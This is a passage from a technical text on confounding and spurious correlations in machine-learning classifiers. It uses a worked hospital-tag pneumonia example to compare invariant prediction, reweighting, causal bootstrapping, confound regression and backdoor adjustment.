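If the goal is accuracy in another setting, relying on the marker is a mistake when its association with the label is too weak there. In the hospital example, let q be the probability that a patient's label matches the hospital, P(Y = C), which was 0.9 in training. Suppose q changes while half the patients still come from each hospital and half still have pneumonia. The classifier that follows the tag has accuracy q, and the classifier that follows the lung sign always has accuracy 0.8, so the tag is less accurate when q falls below 0.8. At q = 0.5 following the tag is no better than flipping a coin, and at q = 0.1 it gives the wrong answer nine times in ten.

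The break-even point depends on the measure of performance. Take the classifier that reports the four probabilities from the earlier table, which ranks everyone with hospital 1's tag above everyone else and uses the lung sign to rank patients with the same tag. A random sick patient has a higher-ranked tag than a random healthy one with probability q². The two have the same tag with probability 2q(1 − q), and then the lung sign ranks them correctly 80% of the time (counting ties as half). So

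```
AUROC = q² + 0.8 · 2q(1 − q) = 1.6q − 0.6q²
```

The classifier's AUROC falls to 0.8 at q = 2/3, which equals the AUROC of the lung sign alone. At q = 0.7, the classifier is worse than the lung sign at diagnosing pneumonia but still better at ranking patients by risk.

The linear model from the previous section allows for changes of any size. Let γ = 0.8, σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.25. Least squares then gives the signal a weight of 0.328 and the marker a weight of 0.430. Now let the confounder's effect on the label change to γ′ in use, with the variance of Y held at 1, and keep the trained weights. The average squared error is

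```
0.790 − 0.578γ′
```

A predictor that uses S alone has a weight of 0.5 and an error of 0.5 whatever γ′ is.

| Effect of the confounder in use (γ′) | S and M, trained weights | S alone | S and M, refitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (as in training) | 0.328 | 0.50 | 0.328 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0 (the link vanishes) | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 (the link reverses) | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.328 |

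The break-even point is γ′ ≈ 0.50, so the association can lose more than a third of its strength before the marker does net harm. If the association reverses, the error is 1.25, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting the mean. The last column shows that the marker is just as informative after the reversal as before, and only its weight is wrong.

For any fixed weights, the error is linear in γ′. When γ′ is uncertain, the expected error therefore depends only on the expected value of γ′, and the weights fitted to that value minimise it. If the expected value is 0.6, whatever the spread, the best weight on the marker is smaller than the one learned in training, but not zero. Dropping the marker minimises expected error only if the expected association is zero.

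### The best predictor in the worst case

Some users care less about the average than about the worst outcome. S alone has an error of 0.5 in every row of the table. When γ′ = 0, no predictor can do better, because the marker then has no connection with the label. So if γ′ = 0 is possible, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than S alone. If the lowest possible γ′ is 0.5, the predictor with the lowest worst-case error is the one fitted to γ′ = 0.5. It gives the marker a weight of 0.22, and its error never exceeds 0.44.

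A general theorem makes the same point about causes. Suppose Y = β·X + ε, where the input X includes every direct cause of Y, β is zero for everything else, and ε is noise independent of X with mean zero. Let a shift set the whole input to any value x from outside. A linear predictor with weights b then has expected squared error

```
((β − b)·x)² + Var(ε)
```

If b differs from β anywhere, some x makes this error as large as we like. If b = β, the error equals Var(ε) for every x. The causal coefficients therefore have the lowest worst-case error. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who recognised in 1943 that the relationship between an outcome and its causes stays the same when something disturbs the causes. Meinshausen showed that the linear causal predictor is the only solution to the worst-case problem when shifts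 of arbitrary strength can act on every variable except Y, and others have studied which smaller sets of shifts give the same answer (*Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, 2023).

The theorem makes strong assumptions, and a confounder can break most of them.

**The shift must not change the mechanism that produces the label Y**, either by acting on Y directly or by altering how Y depends on its causes. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) examines the case where a hidden confounder is one of the label's causes. There is a stable relationship to learn if the confounder's link to the marker varies between environments but its effect on the label does not. If its effect on the label varies, no stable relationship exists, and invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for relationships shared by all environments, systematically fails.

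**The shifts must be allowed to be arbitrarily large.** If shifts are limited, predictors that use other variables can have lower error than the causal predictor, as in the example with γ′ of at least 0.5. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) describes least squares and the causal coefficients as two ends of a spectrum. Anchor regression gives solutions between them, with a tuning parameter that sets how strong a shift the predictor should withstand. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) confirmed in simulations that causal features do better only under a strong shift. On all 16 natural datasets they tried, predictors using every feature did better.

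**The input must include all the label's causes.** Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, analyse a case where it does not. Let A be a measured cause, U an unmeasured one, and M a marker, with

```
Y = U + A + noise
M = U − A + noise
```

where U, A and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. U is a confounder of M and Y. The predictor that uses only the measured cause is Ŷ = A, with an error of 2. The predictor that also uses the marker is Ŷ = (3A + M)/2, with an error of 1.5. Two kinds of shift now have opposite effects:

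- If the mean of U moves by μ, the errors become 2 + μ² and 1.5 + μ²/4. The marker picks up part of the change, so it becomes more valuable as the shift grows.
- If M acquires extra noise of variance δ², the error of the predictor that uses it becomes 1.5 + δ²/4. This exceeds 2 once δ² is greater than 2, and then the marker is better left out.

So a predictor that uses only causes can be the more fragile of the two. When the mean of U shifts, no combination of the measured variables has a constant relationship with the label, so a method that searches for one will fail.

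A scan contains none of the causes of pneumonia. If the labels come from laboratory tests, a pneumonia classifier restricted to causes could therefore only predict the overall rate of pneumonia for every scan. That would be the best policy only if a shift in the data could change how the lungs look in the image as freely as it can change the tag.

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, address this by specifying which variables can change when people respond to a published predictor. Their example is an insurer that sets car premiums using the number of safety features and the colour of the car. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. Adding safety features therefore lowers both the premium and the risk, while choosing another colour lowers only the premium. If a predictor uses only causes of the outcome, people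 cannot lower the prediction without changing the outcome.

A predictor based only on the label's causes ignores effects of the label that nobody can manipulate. Kühne and colleagues therefore use the stable blanket, which leaves out the manipulable effects of the label and everything downstream of them, but keeps the other informative variables. For two common classes of objective that the people responding might have, they proved that predictors based on the stable blanket are never worse than those based on the causes. Under certain conditions these predictors also have the best worst-case performance, and the paper's counterexamples show that these conditions cannot in general be dropped. By the same reasoning, if only the tag can change, the predictor keeps the lung sign and discards the tag. However, *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) proves that a predictor using all the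 stable information can have a larger worst-case error than one using only part of it.

### Counterfactual invariance

These results treat the input as a list of separate variables, some of them causes of the label. A photograph or a product review doesn't come divided up like this. Veitch and colleagues start instead from an attribute Z that should not affect the prediction, such as the hospital or the sentiment of a text. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor f gives the same output for every version of the input:

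```
f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))   for all z and z′
```

with exceptions of probability zero. Changing the attribute then never changes the prediction.

We can't check this in ordinary data, because each patient was scanned at only one hospital. But counterfactual invariance implies a pattern that we can check. Let X⊥ be the part of the input that Z does not affect. A counterfactually invariant predictor depends only on X⊥, so any independence between X⊥ and Z carries over to the prediction. The causal graph determines which independence that is. If an unmeasured confounder U links Z and the label, the relevant paths are

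```
anti-causal:  X⊥ ← Y ← U → Z
causal:       X⊥ → Y ← U → Z
```

In the anti-causal graph, the label Y is the middle of a chain, so the prediction must be independent of Z given Y. In the causal graph, Y is a collider, so the prediction must be independent of Z without conditioning on Y. If selection rather than confounding links Z to Y in a causal task, the prediction must again be independent of Z given Y, because Y lies between X⊥ and the variable that decides inclusion in the data. This last case requires the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that the rest of the input gives no further information about Y once X⊥ and Z are known.

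Fairness researchers use both independence conditions when Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race. They call independence given the label equalised odds, and unconditional independence demographic parity. Veitch and colleagues point out that the causal structure determines whether counterfactual invariance implies equalised odds or demographic parity.

In the hospital example with laboratory labels, the classifier that follows the lung sign flags 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals. This is the independence that the anti-causal graph requires. The classifier flags 74% of all patients at hospital 1 and 26% at hospital 0, so it fails the test for the causal graph, which requires equal proportions. Training it to pass that test anyway would make it miss more sick patients at hospital 1, raise more false alarms at hospital 0, or both. Veitch and colleagues'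 experiments on product reviews also show that enforcing the wrong independence can backfire.

They then ask when counterfactual invariance helps on new data. They consider shifts that leave the causal graph and the proportion of each label the same, and change only the distribution of the confounder or the rule for selecting cases. The best counterfactually invariant predictor on the training data is also the best one after any such shift if

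- the task is anti-causal, or
- the task is causal, the association is purely spurious, and it comes from selection alone, or
- the task is causal, the association is purely spurious, it comes from confounding alone, and the confounder and the input have separate, additive effects on the label.

Additivity matters because a confounder that changes how the text affects the label would give the text a different meaning in each setting.

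This guarantee is only about the best invariant predictor, and a predictor that isn't invariant may do better. Veitch and colleagues proved that the best invariant predictor does not in general have the lowest worst-case error among all predictors. Part of the input may depend on both the label and Z, and an invariant predictor has to ignore that part even if it is informative in every setting. The best invariant predictor does have the lowest worst-case error if the association is purely spurious and every value of Z occurs with at least two different labels. The hospital example meets these conditions, since each hospital has both sick and healthy patients. As with S alone in the linear model, the predictor based on the lung sign has the same error at every q, and no predictor beats it at q = 0.5, so none has a lower worst-case error.

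### Passing the test without being invariant

A predictor can satisfy the required independence and still depend on Z in every case. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example with two fair coins. One coin is Z, and the output is 1 if exactly one coin lands heads. The output is independent of Z because it is 1 half the time whichever way Z lands, but turning over only Z always changes the output.

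Predictions can be independent of Z without being counterfactually invariant to it, because independence constrains the proportion of cases flagged for each value of Z but not which cases are flagged. If a classifier flags half the cases when Z = 0 and half when Z = 1, these may be the same cases or entirely different ones, so changing Z could affect anywhere from none to all of the predictions. If it flags 10% in both groups, changing Z could affect up to 20%. Fawkes and Evans proved that no set of independences puts a general limit on the proportion affected.

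Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor can satisfy the independence without being invariant, and they add two more ways this can happen. Some values of Z may never occur in the training data, and the causal graph may omit a common cause of Z and the input. They regard the independence as the closest substitute for invariance that observational data can provide. If the graph is right, a predictor that fails the independence test is not invariant. Passing shows little about individual cases, and checking those still requires editing the attribute.

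Fawkes and Evans also found that in almost every causal model with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant predictors are those that use nothing Z affects. If Z affects every part of the input, only constant predictors are invariant. A hospital's scanner plausibly affects every pixel of its images, so an exactly invariant classifier might have to ignore the scan. In practice, the goal can only be to make the prediction depend on the hospital as little as possible.

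### Confounding through stable mechanisms

Researchers sometimes want a classifier to use a confounder. Clark and colleagues argue that learning from confounded associations is "not inherently problematic" and that the danger is in unstable associations. In their example, a genetic disposition causes behavioural symptoms, which lead to a diagnosis, and also causes abnormalities on medical images. Gene sequencing may be too expensive, so researchers train a model to predict the diagnosis from the images. The gene is a confounder, but both of its links are biological, so one might expect the model to work in other populations. The association between a photographer's watermark and pictures of dogs is less stable, because the photographer may start taking pictures of cats.

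The argument is sound as far as it goes, but stable links are not quite enough. The probability of disease given the abnormality also depends on how common the gene is:

```
P(Y | M) = Σ_c P(Y | C = c) · P(C = c | M)
```

Suppose a gene raises the risk of disease from 5% to 50%, and the abnormality appears in 90% of carriers and 10% of other people. If 20% of a population carry the gene, 36% of people with the abnormality have the disease. If 2% carry it, only 12% do, even though the gene has the same effects. A model trained on the first population should still rank patients usefully in the second, because the abnormality still indicates higher risk, but its predicted probabilities for people with the abnormality would be about three times too high. Predictions based on genuine symptoms also become too high when a disease becomes rarer, which is why Clark and colleagues note that any distribution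 shift can harm a model, whether or not its features are confounded.

Sometimes a model fails because it ignores the confounder. Suppose hospital 1 now contributes 80% of the scans instead of half, and each hospital keeps its own rate of pneumonia. All four probabilities in the earlier table remain correct, because the tag identifies the hospital exactly. A model trained on the lung sign alone predicts an 80% chance of pneumonia for patients with the sign, but the true figure is now 92%. Whether the tag or the lung sign transfers better depends on which link changes.

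### Using the marker after the association has changed

In the linear model, refitting the weights after the association reversed reduced the error to 0.328. Refitting normally requires labelled data from the new setting. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues (2023) showed that under certain conditions unlabelled data are enough, because predictions from the stable feature can be used in place of labels.

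In the hospital example, suppose that the association reverses to q = 0.1, and we have new scans but no laboratory results. We know that the lung sign appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. If a proportion p of the patients with hospital 1's tag are sick, the sign should appear in 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) of their scans. We find it in 26% of them, so p = 0.1. We can therefore tell without any labels that the tag now indicates health. Combining the corrected tag with the lung sign gives 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for the lung sign alone and 10% for the old classifier.

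The general version replaces the lung sign with a provisional label Ỹ drawn from any stable predictor. If Ỹ is correct for a fraction e₀ of negative cases and e₁ of positive ones, then

```
P(Y=1 | M) = (P(Ỹ=1 | M) + e₀ − 1) / (e₀ + e₁ − 1)
```

This requires a stable feature that has the same relationship with the label in every environment, predicts the label at least slightly better than chance in the new one, and is independent of the marker given the label. In principle the feature can be weak, because weakness only increases the amount of unlabelled data needed. Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data where the stable feature matched the label 75% of the time and the marker's association reversed between training and use. Ordinary training scored 10%, an invariant predictor 75%, and their method 89%. The best possible score was 90%. Their method did almost as well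 on data that violated the independence condition, which they could only partly explain. On Camelyon17, a medical image dataset, all the methods compared performed about equally well.

The hardest condition to meet in practice is having a stable predictor whose probabilities are accurate. In the hospital example, the unlabelled scans show that agreement between the lung sign and the tag has fallen from 74% to 26%. This would happen if the tag had reversed its meaning, but also if the lung sign had reversed and the tag were still as reliable. We can tell which one to correct only by assuming that the lung sign is stable, and that assumption has to come from knowledge of how the disease affects the lungs.

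Zuo and Wang propose a more limited adaptation that keeps the weights fixed and chooses which variables to use in each new environment. Their algorithm fits one predictor for each set of variables, then learns from several training environments which predictor does best for given variances and correlations of the inputs. In the example with U, A and M, extra noise in the marker raises its variance without affecting A, so the algorithm can detect the noise and drop the marker. It doesn't require knowledge of which variables are causes, but it does require training environments where the marker did harm as well as ones where it helped. It outperformed fixed sets of variables in simulations and two applications, though the gains were small in one, predicting income from census data. Zuo and Wang proved that no summary of the unlabelled inputs is sufficient for choosing the variables if a shift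 in the unmeasured cause and a shift in its marker change the inputs in the same way but require different variables.

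## Interventions that close the path when the confounder is measured

If researchers know which hospital each training scan came from, they can deal with the tag before its association with the label changes. They can alter the training data so that the tag stops predicting the label, or alter the test data to check whether a trained classifier uses the tag. The path to close is Y ← C → M → Ŷ, and each intervention acts on a different part of it.

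### Which arrow each intervention cuts

The table shows four interventions on the hospital example with laboratory labels. The third column gives the accuracy of the classifier that follows the tag, measured on the altered data. The last column describes the classifier that ordinary training on the altered data would produce.

| Intervention | Effect on the graph | Accuracy of following the tag | Result of training |
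|---|---|---|---|
| Set each patient's disease by coin flip | cuts C → Y | 50% | follows the lung sign |
| Replace each tag with a random one | cuts C → M | 50% | follows the lung sign |
| Use scans from hospital 1 only | blocks the fork at C | 90% | predicts pneumonia for everyone |
| Choose each patient's hospital by coin flip | none | 90% | follows the tag |

A curator cannot randomly assign pneumonia to patients, but can produce the same distribution as random assignment by picking equal numbers of sick and healthy patients at each hospital. Traces of the hospital in the image are then no longer correlated with the label, even those nobody has noticed.

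Editing the tag cuts C → M for that tag only. If the scanner also leaves a characteristic grain in the image, a classifier trained on the edited scans can use the grain instead. Erasing the tag in training works as well as randomising it, provided that users also erase it from the scans they later classify. For testing a finished classifier, swapping in the other hospital's tag is more informative than erasing the tag, because a classifier that has never seen a scan without a tag may respond unpredictably to a blank corner.

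Among scans from a single hospital, the tag is constant, so it can't predict anything. But a classifier trained only at hospital 1 learns a 97% probability of pneumonia with the lung sign and 69% without it, so it predicts pneumonia for everyone. At hospital 0, those predictions are right 10% of the time. The classifier still ranks patients equally well at both hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.80. Holding the confounder fixed removes the tag's contribution but leaves hospital 1's rate of pneumonia built into the probabilities.

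Assigning patients to hospitals at random does not remove the confounding, because the hospital still determines both the tag and the rate of pneumonia. Randomisation works in a drug trial because it decides the treatment, which is one of the two variables being compared, whereas here it decides the common cause of the tag and the label. This conclusion depends on taking the graph literally. If the real common cause were the neighbourhood a patient lives in, which affects the risk of pneumonia and determines which hospital the patient goes to, random assignment would cut the arrow from neighbourhood to hospital, and the tag would stop predicting the label.

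Changing the test scans shows what the classifier relies on without changing the classifier itself. The classifier that outputs the four probabilities in the earlier table has an AUROC of 0.95 on the original mix of patients, but 0.65 when each hospital has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. Changing the training scans alters what the classifier learns. If researchers balance the training data but evaluate on the original mix, accuracy will fall from 90% to 80%, and they may wrongly conclude that balancing made the classifier worse.

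### Reweighting imitates setting the label

Discarding scans until the hospitals are balanced wastes data. Weighting the scans has the same effect, and the weights follow from the graph. The joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on the variable's parents:

```
P(c, y, m, s) = P(c) · P(y | c) · P(m | c) · P(s | y)
```

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues give the general rule for interventions in their survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022): remove the factor of the variable that somebody sets, and keep the others. Suppose we set the label by a lottery in which each value has its usual overall frequency. This replaces P(y | c) with P(y), so the new distribution is

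```
P(c) · P(y) · P(m | c) · P(s | y)  =  P(c, y, m, s) · P(y) / P(y | c)
```

Weighting each training case by P(y)/P(y | c) simulates the intervention do(Y). The backdoor criterion gives the same answer if we take the label as the treatment, because C blocks the path Y ← C → M and is not a descendant of Y.

In the hospital example, a case whose label matches its hospital gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, and a case that doesn't match gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Out of 1,000 patients at hospital 1, the 900 sick ones count as 500 and the 100 healthy ones also count as 500. With these weights, the tag carries no information about pneumonia, which has a probability of 80% with the lung sign and 20% without it, whichever tag the scan has. Balancing the labels or the hospitals overall would not achieve this, because both are already split evenly in the original data.

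*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) uses the same weight, written as P(y)P(c)/P(y, c), and proves that the most accurate predictor on the reweighted distribution uses only the part of the input through which the label acts. This predictor is also the best of those whose error stays the same however the link between label and confounder changes. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) also uses this weight and calls the reweighted distribution the nuisance-randomised distribution.

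The price is a noisier estimate, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate it. A standard measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

```
(Σ w)² / Σ w²  =  n / (0.9 · 0.556² + 0.1 · 5²)  =  0.36 n
```

If the label matches the hospital with probability q, reweighting reduces the effective sample size to a fraction 4q(1 − q) of the original. A thousand scans are then equivalent to 360 at q = 0.9 and about 40 at q = 0.99. At q = 1, the weights are undefined because some combinations of label and hospital never occur, which violates the positivity condition from the drug example.

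To reduce the noise, Makar and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective. The penalty grows with the difference between the network's internal representations of cases with different values of the confounder. They calculate it on reweighted data because, in the original mix of hospital patients, a classifier that follows the lung sign rightly flags more patients at hospital 1. The penalty would therefore push training away from that classifier. After reweighting, the same classifier flags half the patients at each hospital.

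Weights can also lose their effect in large networks. Giving a scan a weight of 5 is like including five copies of it, and Nagarajan and colleagues' duplication experiment relied on the fact that copies don't change the max-margin solution. A network that can fit every training example, and that trains for long enough, should therefore learn much the same classifier with or without the weights. Discarding scans does change the max-margin solution, because it removes examples that the classifier would have to fit, but keeping every mismatched scan and one in nine of the others leaves only 20% of the data. A third option, group-robust training, adjusts the weights during training to favour whichever combination of label and confounder has the highest error.

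### Causal bootstrapping

Little and Badawy (2020), in *Causal bootstrapping*, turn the same idea into a way of generating new training sets, so that any learning algorithm can use it without modification. For a classifier with a measured confounder, the procedure is:

1. Estimate P(y | c) from the records.
2. For each label y, collect the cases with that label and draw from them with replacement, giving each case a chance proportional to 1/P(y | c).
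3. Train the classifier on the draws.

If 900 of 1,000 sick patients come from hospital 1 and 100 from hospital 0, each patient from hospital 1 and each from hospital 0 are drawn with chances in the ratio 1.11 to 10, so half the draws come from each hospital. For a yes-or-no treatment, averaging the weighted cases gives the standard inverse probability estimate, the same calculation used earlier, where each man who took the drug counted 4.1 times. Little and Badawy also derive weights for other graphs, including front-door ones.

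The procedure was tested on handwritten 2s and 6s whose brightness depended on the digit. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, trained on these images correctly classified 96% of new images with the same pattern and 58% of images in which brightness and digit were unrelated. When trained on the resampled images instead, it correctly classified 97% and 93%, respectively.

The medical example combined voice recordings from three studies of Parkinson's disease, which differed in country, language and number of recordings. A random forest trained on the combined data scored 90% on similar data, but 57% on data where the study no longer predicted the diagnosis. After resampling, it scored 73% on the first kind of data and 69% on the second. The 69% is a much better measure of how well these voice features predict the disease than the 90%.

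Resampling repeats cases, so copies of one recording can end up in both the training and test sets. A model that memorises recordings would then look better than it is, unless the researcher keeps all copies in the same set. The procedure also needs a good estimate of P(y | c), which is hard to get when the confounder consists of many variables.

### Where balancing goes wrong

The derivation of the weights assumed that the label causes the signal. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that, in other graphs, balanced data need not behave like data from the graph with the unwanted link removed.

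In the hospital example, balancing the labels within each hospital can make the tag informative when it wasn't before. Suppose annotators label scans by looking only at the lung sign, which appears on 90% of scans at hospital 1 and 10% at hospital 0, and their label matches the sign 80% of the time. Given the sign, the probability of a positive label is 80% at both hospitals, so a classifier trained without reweighting ignores the tag. At hospital 1, 74% of labels are positive, so balancing gives negative labels a weight of 1.92 and positive ones 0.68. Scans that have the sign but were labeled negative by mistake also get the higher weight. After reweighting, the probability of a positive label given the sign is 58% at hospital 1 and 92% at hospital 0.

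Schrouff and colleagues' experiments show that balancing the data can succeed or fail. In the anti-causal experiment, a network judged whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, and each image had a strip of red or blue noise whose colour correlated with the answer. After training on these confounded images, the network was 94% accurate on similar images and 72% accurate on images where colour and digit were unrelated. Training on balanced images gave 87% and 88% respectively, and the researchers could no longer recover the colour from the network's internal representation.

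In the causal experiment, a language model predicted whether readers had voted an Amazon review helpful, with a marker added to common words such as "the". Joint balancing removed most of the dependence on the marker, but accuracy was only 58% on data where the marker and votes were unrelated. Training with a penalty for predictions that depend on the marker gave higher accuracy across the test sets on the original data than on the balanced data.

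Balancing worked poorly in two further variants of the digit task, even though the label caused the image. In the first, the researchers added a green cross whose position depended on another factor linked to the label, but balanced the data only for the strip. Accuracy was 77% on the balanced data and 65% when neither factor was related to the label. In the second, the colour of the strip depended on the digit as well as on the confounder. Balancing removes the arrow from the confounder to the label, but an arrow also ran from the label to the strip. Accuracy was 0% for the worst combination of label and confounder.

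### Subtracting the confounder from the features

Researchers in neuroimaging and epidemiology often change the features rather than the mix of cases. They regress each feature linearly on the confounder and keep only the residual, the part that the regression doesn't explain. This practice, called confound regression, has two problems.

The obvious one is that it removes some of the signal. Let C, Y and X have variance 1, with

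```
Y = γC + noise
X = αY + βC + noise
```

The covariance of X and Y is α + βγ, of which βγ comes from the backdoor path. Regressing X on C alone gives a coefficient of β + αγ, because C also predicts X through Y. Subtracting (β + αγ)C from X therefore leaves a covariance with Y of α(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.8, this is 36% of the real signal's covariance, α.

Chaibub Neto avoids this by regressing X on both C and the label Y, which estimates α and β separately. Subtracting βC then gives X* = X − βC, which simulates the feature as it would have been if the confounder had no effect on it. The covariance of X* with Y is α. The method requires a complete list of the confounders but not the full causal graph.

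Computing X* for a new patient requires the patient's confounder value but not the label. Adjusting only the training features isn't enough, because the raw features of new patients still contain βC, and the error then depends on how C and Y are related in the new data. In Chaibub Neto's simulations, the covariance between confounder and label was 0.8 in training and ranged from 0.8 to −0.8 across nine test sets. Adjusting both training and test features gave the same error in all nine sets as long as the variance of the label stayed fixed, while adjusting only the training features gave an error that varied between sets.

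Regressing out a confounder can also put information about it into the features, as Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed in *Confound-leakage*. Suppose a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the patient has a cough, is present in 50% of patients at hospital 1 and 51% at hospital 0. Regressing on a two-valued confounder subtracts each group's mean, so the residuals are 0.50 and −0.50 at hospital 1, and 0.49 and −0.51 at hospital 0. The original feature gave almost no information about the hospital, but each patient's residual identifies it exactly. A decision tree, which splits cases at thresholds, can use these residuals to identify the hospital, and in the running example knowing the hospital is enough for 90% accuracy.

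Hamdan and colleagues tested an extreme case of this, using the label itself as the confounder to remove. On heart patient data, a decision tree using two binary features had 117 nodes and an AUROC of 0.74 before the removal, and 5 nodes and an AUROC of 0.99 after it. The effect also occurs with continuous features if their distributions are skewed or have several peaks, because subtracting the mean can move one group's values into a gap between the other group's. After the removal, nonlinear models improved on most of ten benchmark datasets, while a linear model got worse, as expected.

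Their clinical example used 6,016 speech features from 126 people to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The AUROC was 0.71 with the raw features and 0.86 after regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score. Removing a variable that interferes with the signal also improves predictions, so the increase alone doesn't prove leakage. To test for leakage, they shuffled each feature among the participants, which destroyed any real connection with the diagnosis, and then regressed out the depression score. The AUROC was still 0.84, which could only have come from the removal step.

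In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict 66 cognitive test scores from the speech of 231 healthy people, after regressing out sex, age and education. Only two scores, both from the same timed test, were usefully predictable, and their link to speech was consistent with earlier research. But predictions got worse when the researchers skipped the removal step, even though the model then had more information. They concluded that the confounders had leaked into the features, and they also found signs of leakage with removal models other than ordinary linear regression.

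Both groups recommend comparing results with and without the removal, and repeating the removal on shuffled features. Shuffling can miss leakage, as in one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, where leakage showed up only when they shuffled within each group of the confounder. Chaibub Neto's method also subtracts a multiple of C, so a decision tree could exploit its output in the same way. The method's guarantees concern linear models.

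### Backdoor adjustment inside a neural network

Many recent systems apply the adjustment formula directly to a classifier's input:

```
P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_c P(Y | X, c) · P(c)
```

The survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) cites a dozen such works and notes that the formula is hard to apply when the confounder is unobserved. *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023) justifies the formula for X-rays with the same three facts used in the drug example, and assumes that researchers can observe the confounder and divide the data by its values.

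*Debiased Multimodal Understanding for Human Language Sequences* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds the backdoor adjustment formula into a network that judges a speaker's sentiment from video, sound and transcript. The confounder is the speaker, since people have personal habits of expression that a model can mistake for signs of emotion.

1. An extra network extracts features that identify the speaker but say as little as possible about the sentiment.
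2. The system averages these features for each speaker and stores the averages in a dictionary, with one entry per speaker.
3. Each speaker's share of the training clips serves as P(c).
4. The classifier combines the features of a clip with a weighted average of the whole dictionary.

Applying the formula exactly would require running the classifier once per speaker for every clip and averaging the probabilities. Step 4 saves time by averaging before the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, so one run is enough. Averaging the scores first is equivalent to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling it to sum to one, so these papers call it the normalised weighted geometric mean. Adding the module to five existing models improved their results on a standard benchmark by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points.

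### Testing the recipe on the hospital example

With laboratory labels, P(Y = 1 | do(X)) is the overall rate of pneumonia for every scan, here 50%. Adjusting for the hospital doesn't give this rate.

Adjusting for the hospital when the input is the whole scan requires the probability of pneumonia for a scan that has hospital 1's tag but came from hospital 0. No such scan exists, so positivity fails and the network has to extrapolate. Suppose two networks receive both the scan and the recorded hospital. The first has learned to use the lung sign and the recorded hospital, and the second has learned to use the lung sign and the tag. The tag always matches the record in training, so the networks agree on every training case and no amount of such data can distinguish them. For a scan with the lung sign and hospital 1's tag, the first network predicts 97% for one hospital and 31% for the other,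 which average to 64%. The second network predicts 97% whichever hospital we enter, so averaging has no effect and its prediction is as confounded as before.

Reweighting needs much less from the data than the recipe, which requires every scan to be possible at every hospital. That requirement fails whenever a scan shows which hospital it came from. Reweighting requires only that every label occur at every hospital, which is true here because a tenth of the patients at hospital 1 are healthy.

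Blacking out the tag restores positivity. The formula then gives

```
sign present:  0.5 · (36/37) + 0.5 · (4/13) = 0.64
sign absent:   0.5 · (9/13)  + 0.5 · (1/37) = 0.36
```

Balanced data give 0.8 and 0.2, as does a classifier trained on the blacked-out scans without any adjustment. The formula's results differ because it gives each hospital a weight of one half, whereas ordinary probability reflects the fact that 74% of patients with the lung sign are at hospital 1. Equal weights would be right if the sign were a treatment that the hospital gave. But the sign is more common at hospital 1 because pneumonia is, and the formula adjusts for this real connection as if it were confounding. In this example, decisions at a threshold of one half stay the same, but the formula's probabilities understate the evidence in the lungs.

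Averaging before the softmax happens to do better. The relevant scores are log-odds, and in this example they are a sum of two terms:

```
log-odds(Y = 1 | S, c) = (± log 9, for the hospital) + (± log 4, for the lung sign)
```

Averaging over the hospitals cancels the first term and leaves odds of 4 to 1 or 1 to 4, which are probabilities of exactly 0.8 and 0.2. This approximation is closer than the formula to what a doctor needs. The first term cancels completely only because the two hospitals' rates are equally far above and below 50%. With rates of 90% and 50%, the result would correspond to an overall rate of 75% instead of the true 70%, although the weight of the lung sign would still be right. In both cases, the network must have learned separate terms for the hospital and the sign, which the data do not ensure when the image reveals the hospital.

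The recipe can be defended for the many datasets whose labels were made by people looking at the input, because there the input does cause the label and the formula fits. Suppose annotators label the scans by the lung sign but also know the hospital and let it influence them, and the sign itself is more common at one hospital. The graph is then the one from the drug study, with the sign as the treatment and the hospital as the confounder. If the four probabilities are the same as before, 0.64 is the correct value for how often annotators would give a positive label if every scan had the sign.

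This reply holds for sentiment in video clips, where viewers supply the labels, and for tumour outlines drawn by radiologists, although the system then predicts how annotators label. It doesn't solve the positivity problem, because a network that can recognise the hospital or the speaker from the input still has to extrapolate.

### Two systems from 2026

Some systems apply backdoor adjustment without any record of the confounder and have the network learn a dictionary of its values. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, did this for photographs of skin lesions, where imaging artefacts can correlate with the diagnosis. Their network has one branch for lesion features and one for artefacts, and training penalises any information the branches share. The network learns 50 typical artefacts, combines each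 in turn with the lesion features, and averages the 50 predictions with equal weights.

On HAM10000, a dataset of about 10,000 images, the method's balanced accuracy (the mean of the per-class accuracies) was 80.5%. It was 77.0% without the averaging step and 75.2% without the penalty on shared information, while a standard network reached 73.5%. The averaging step added 4 points on each of two other datasets.

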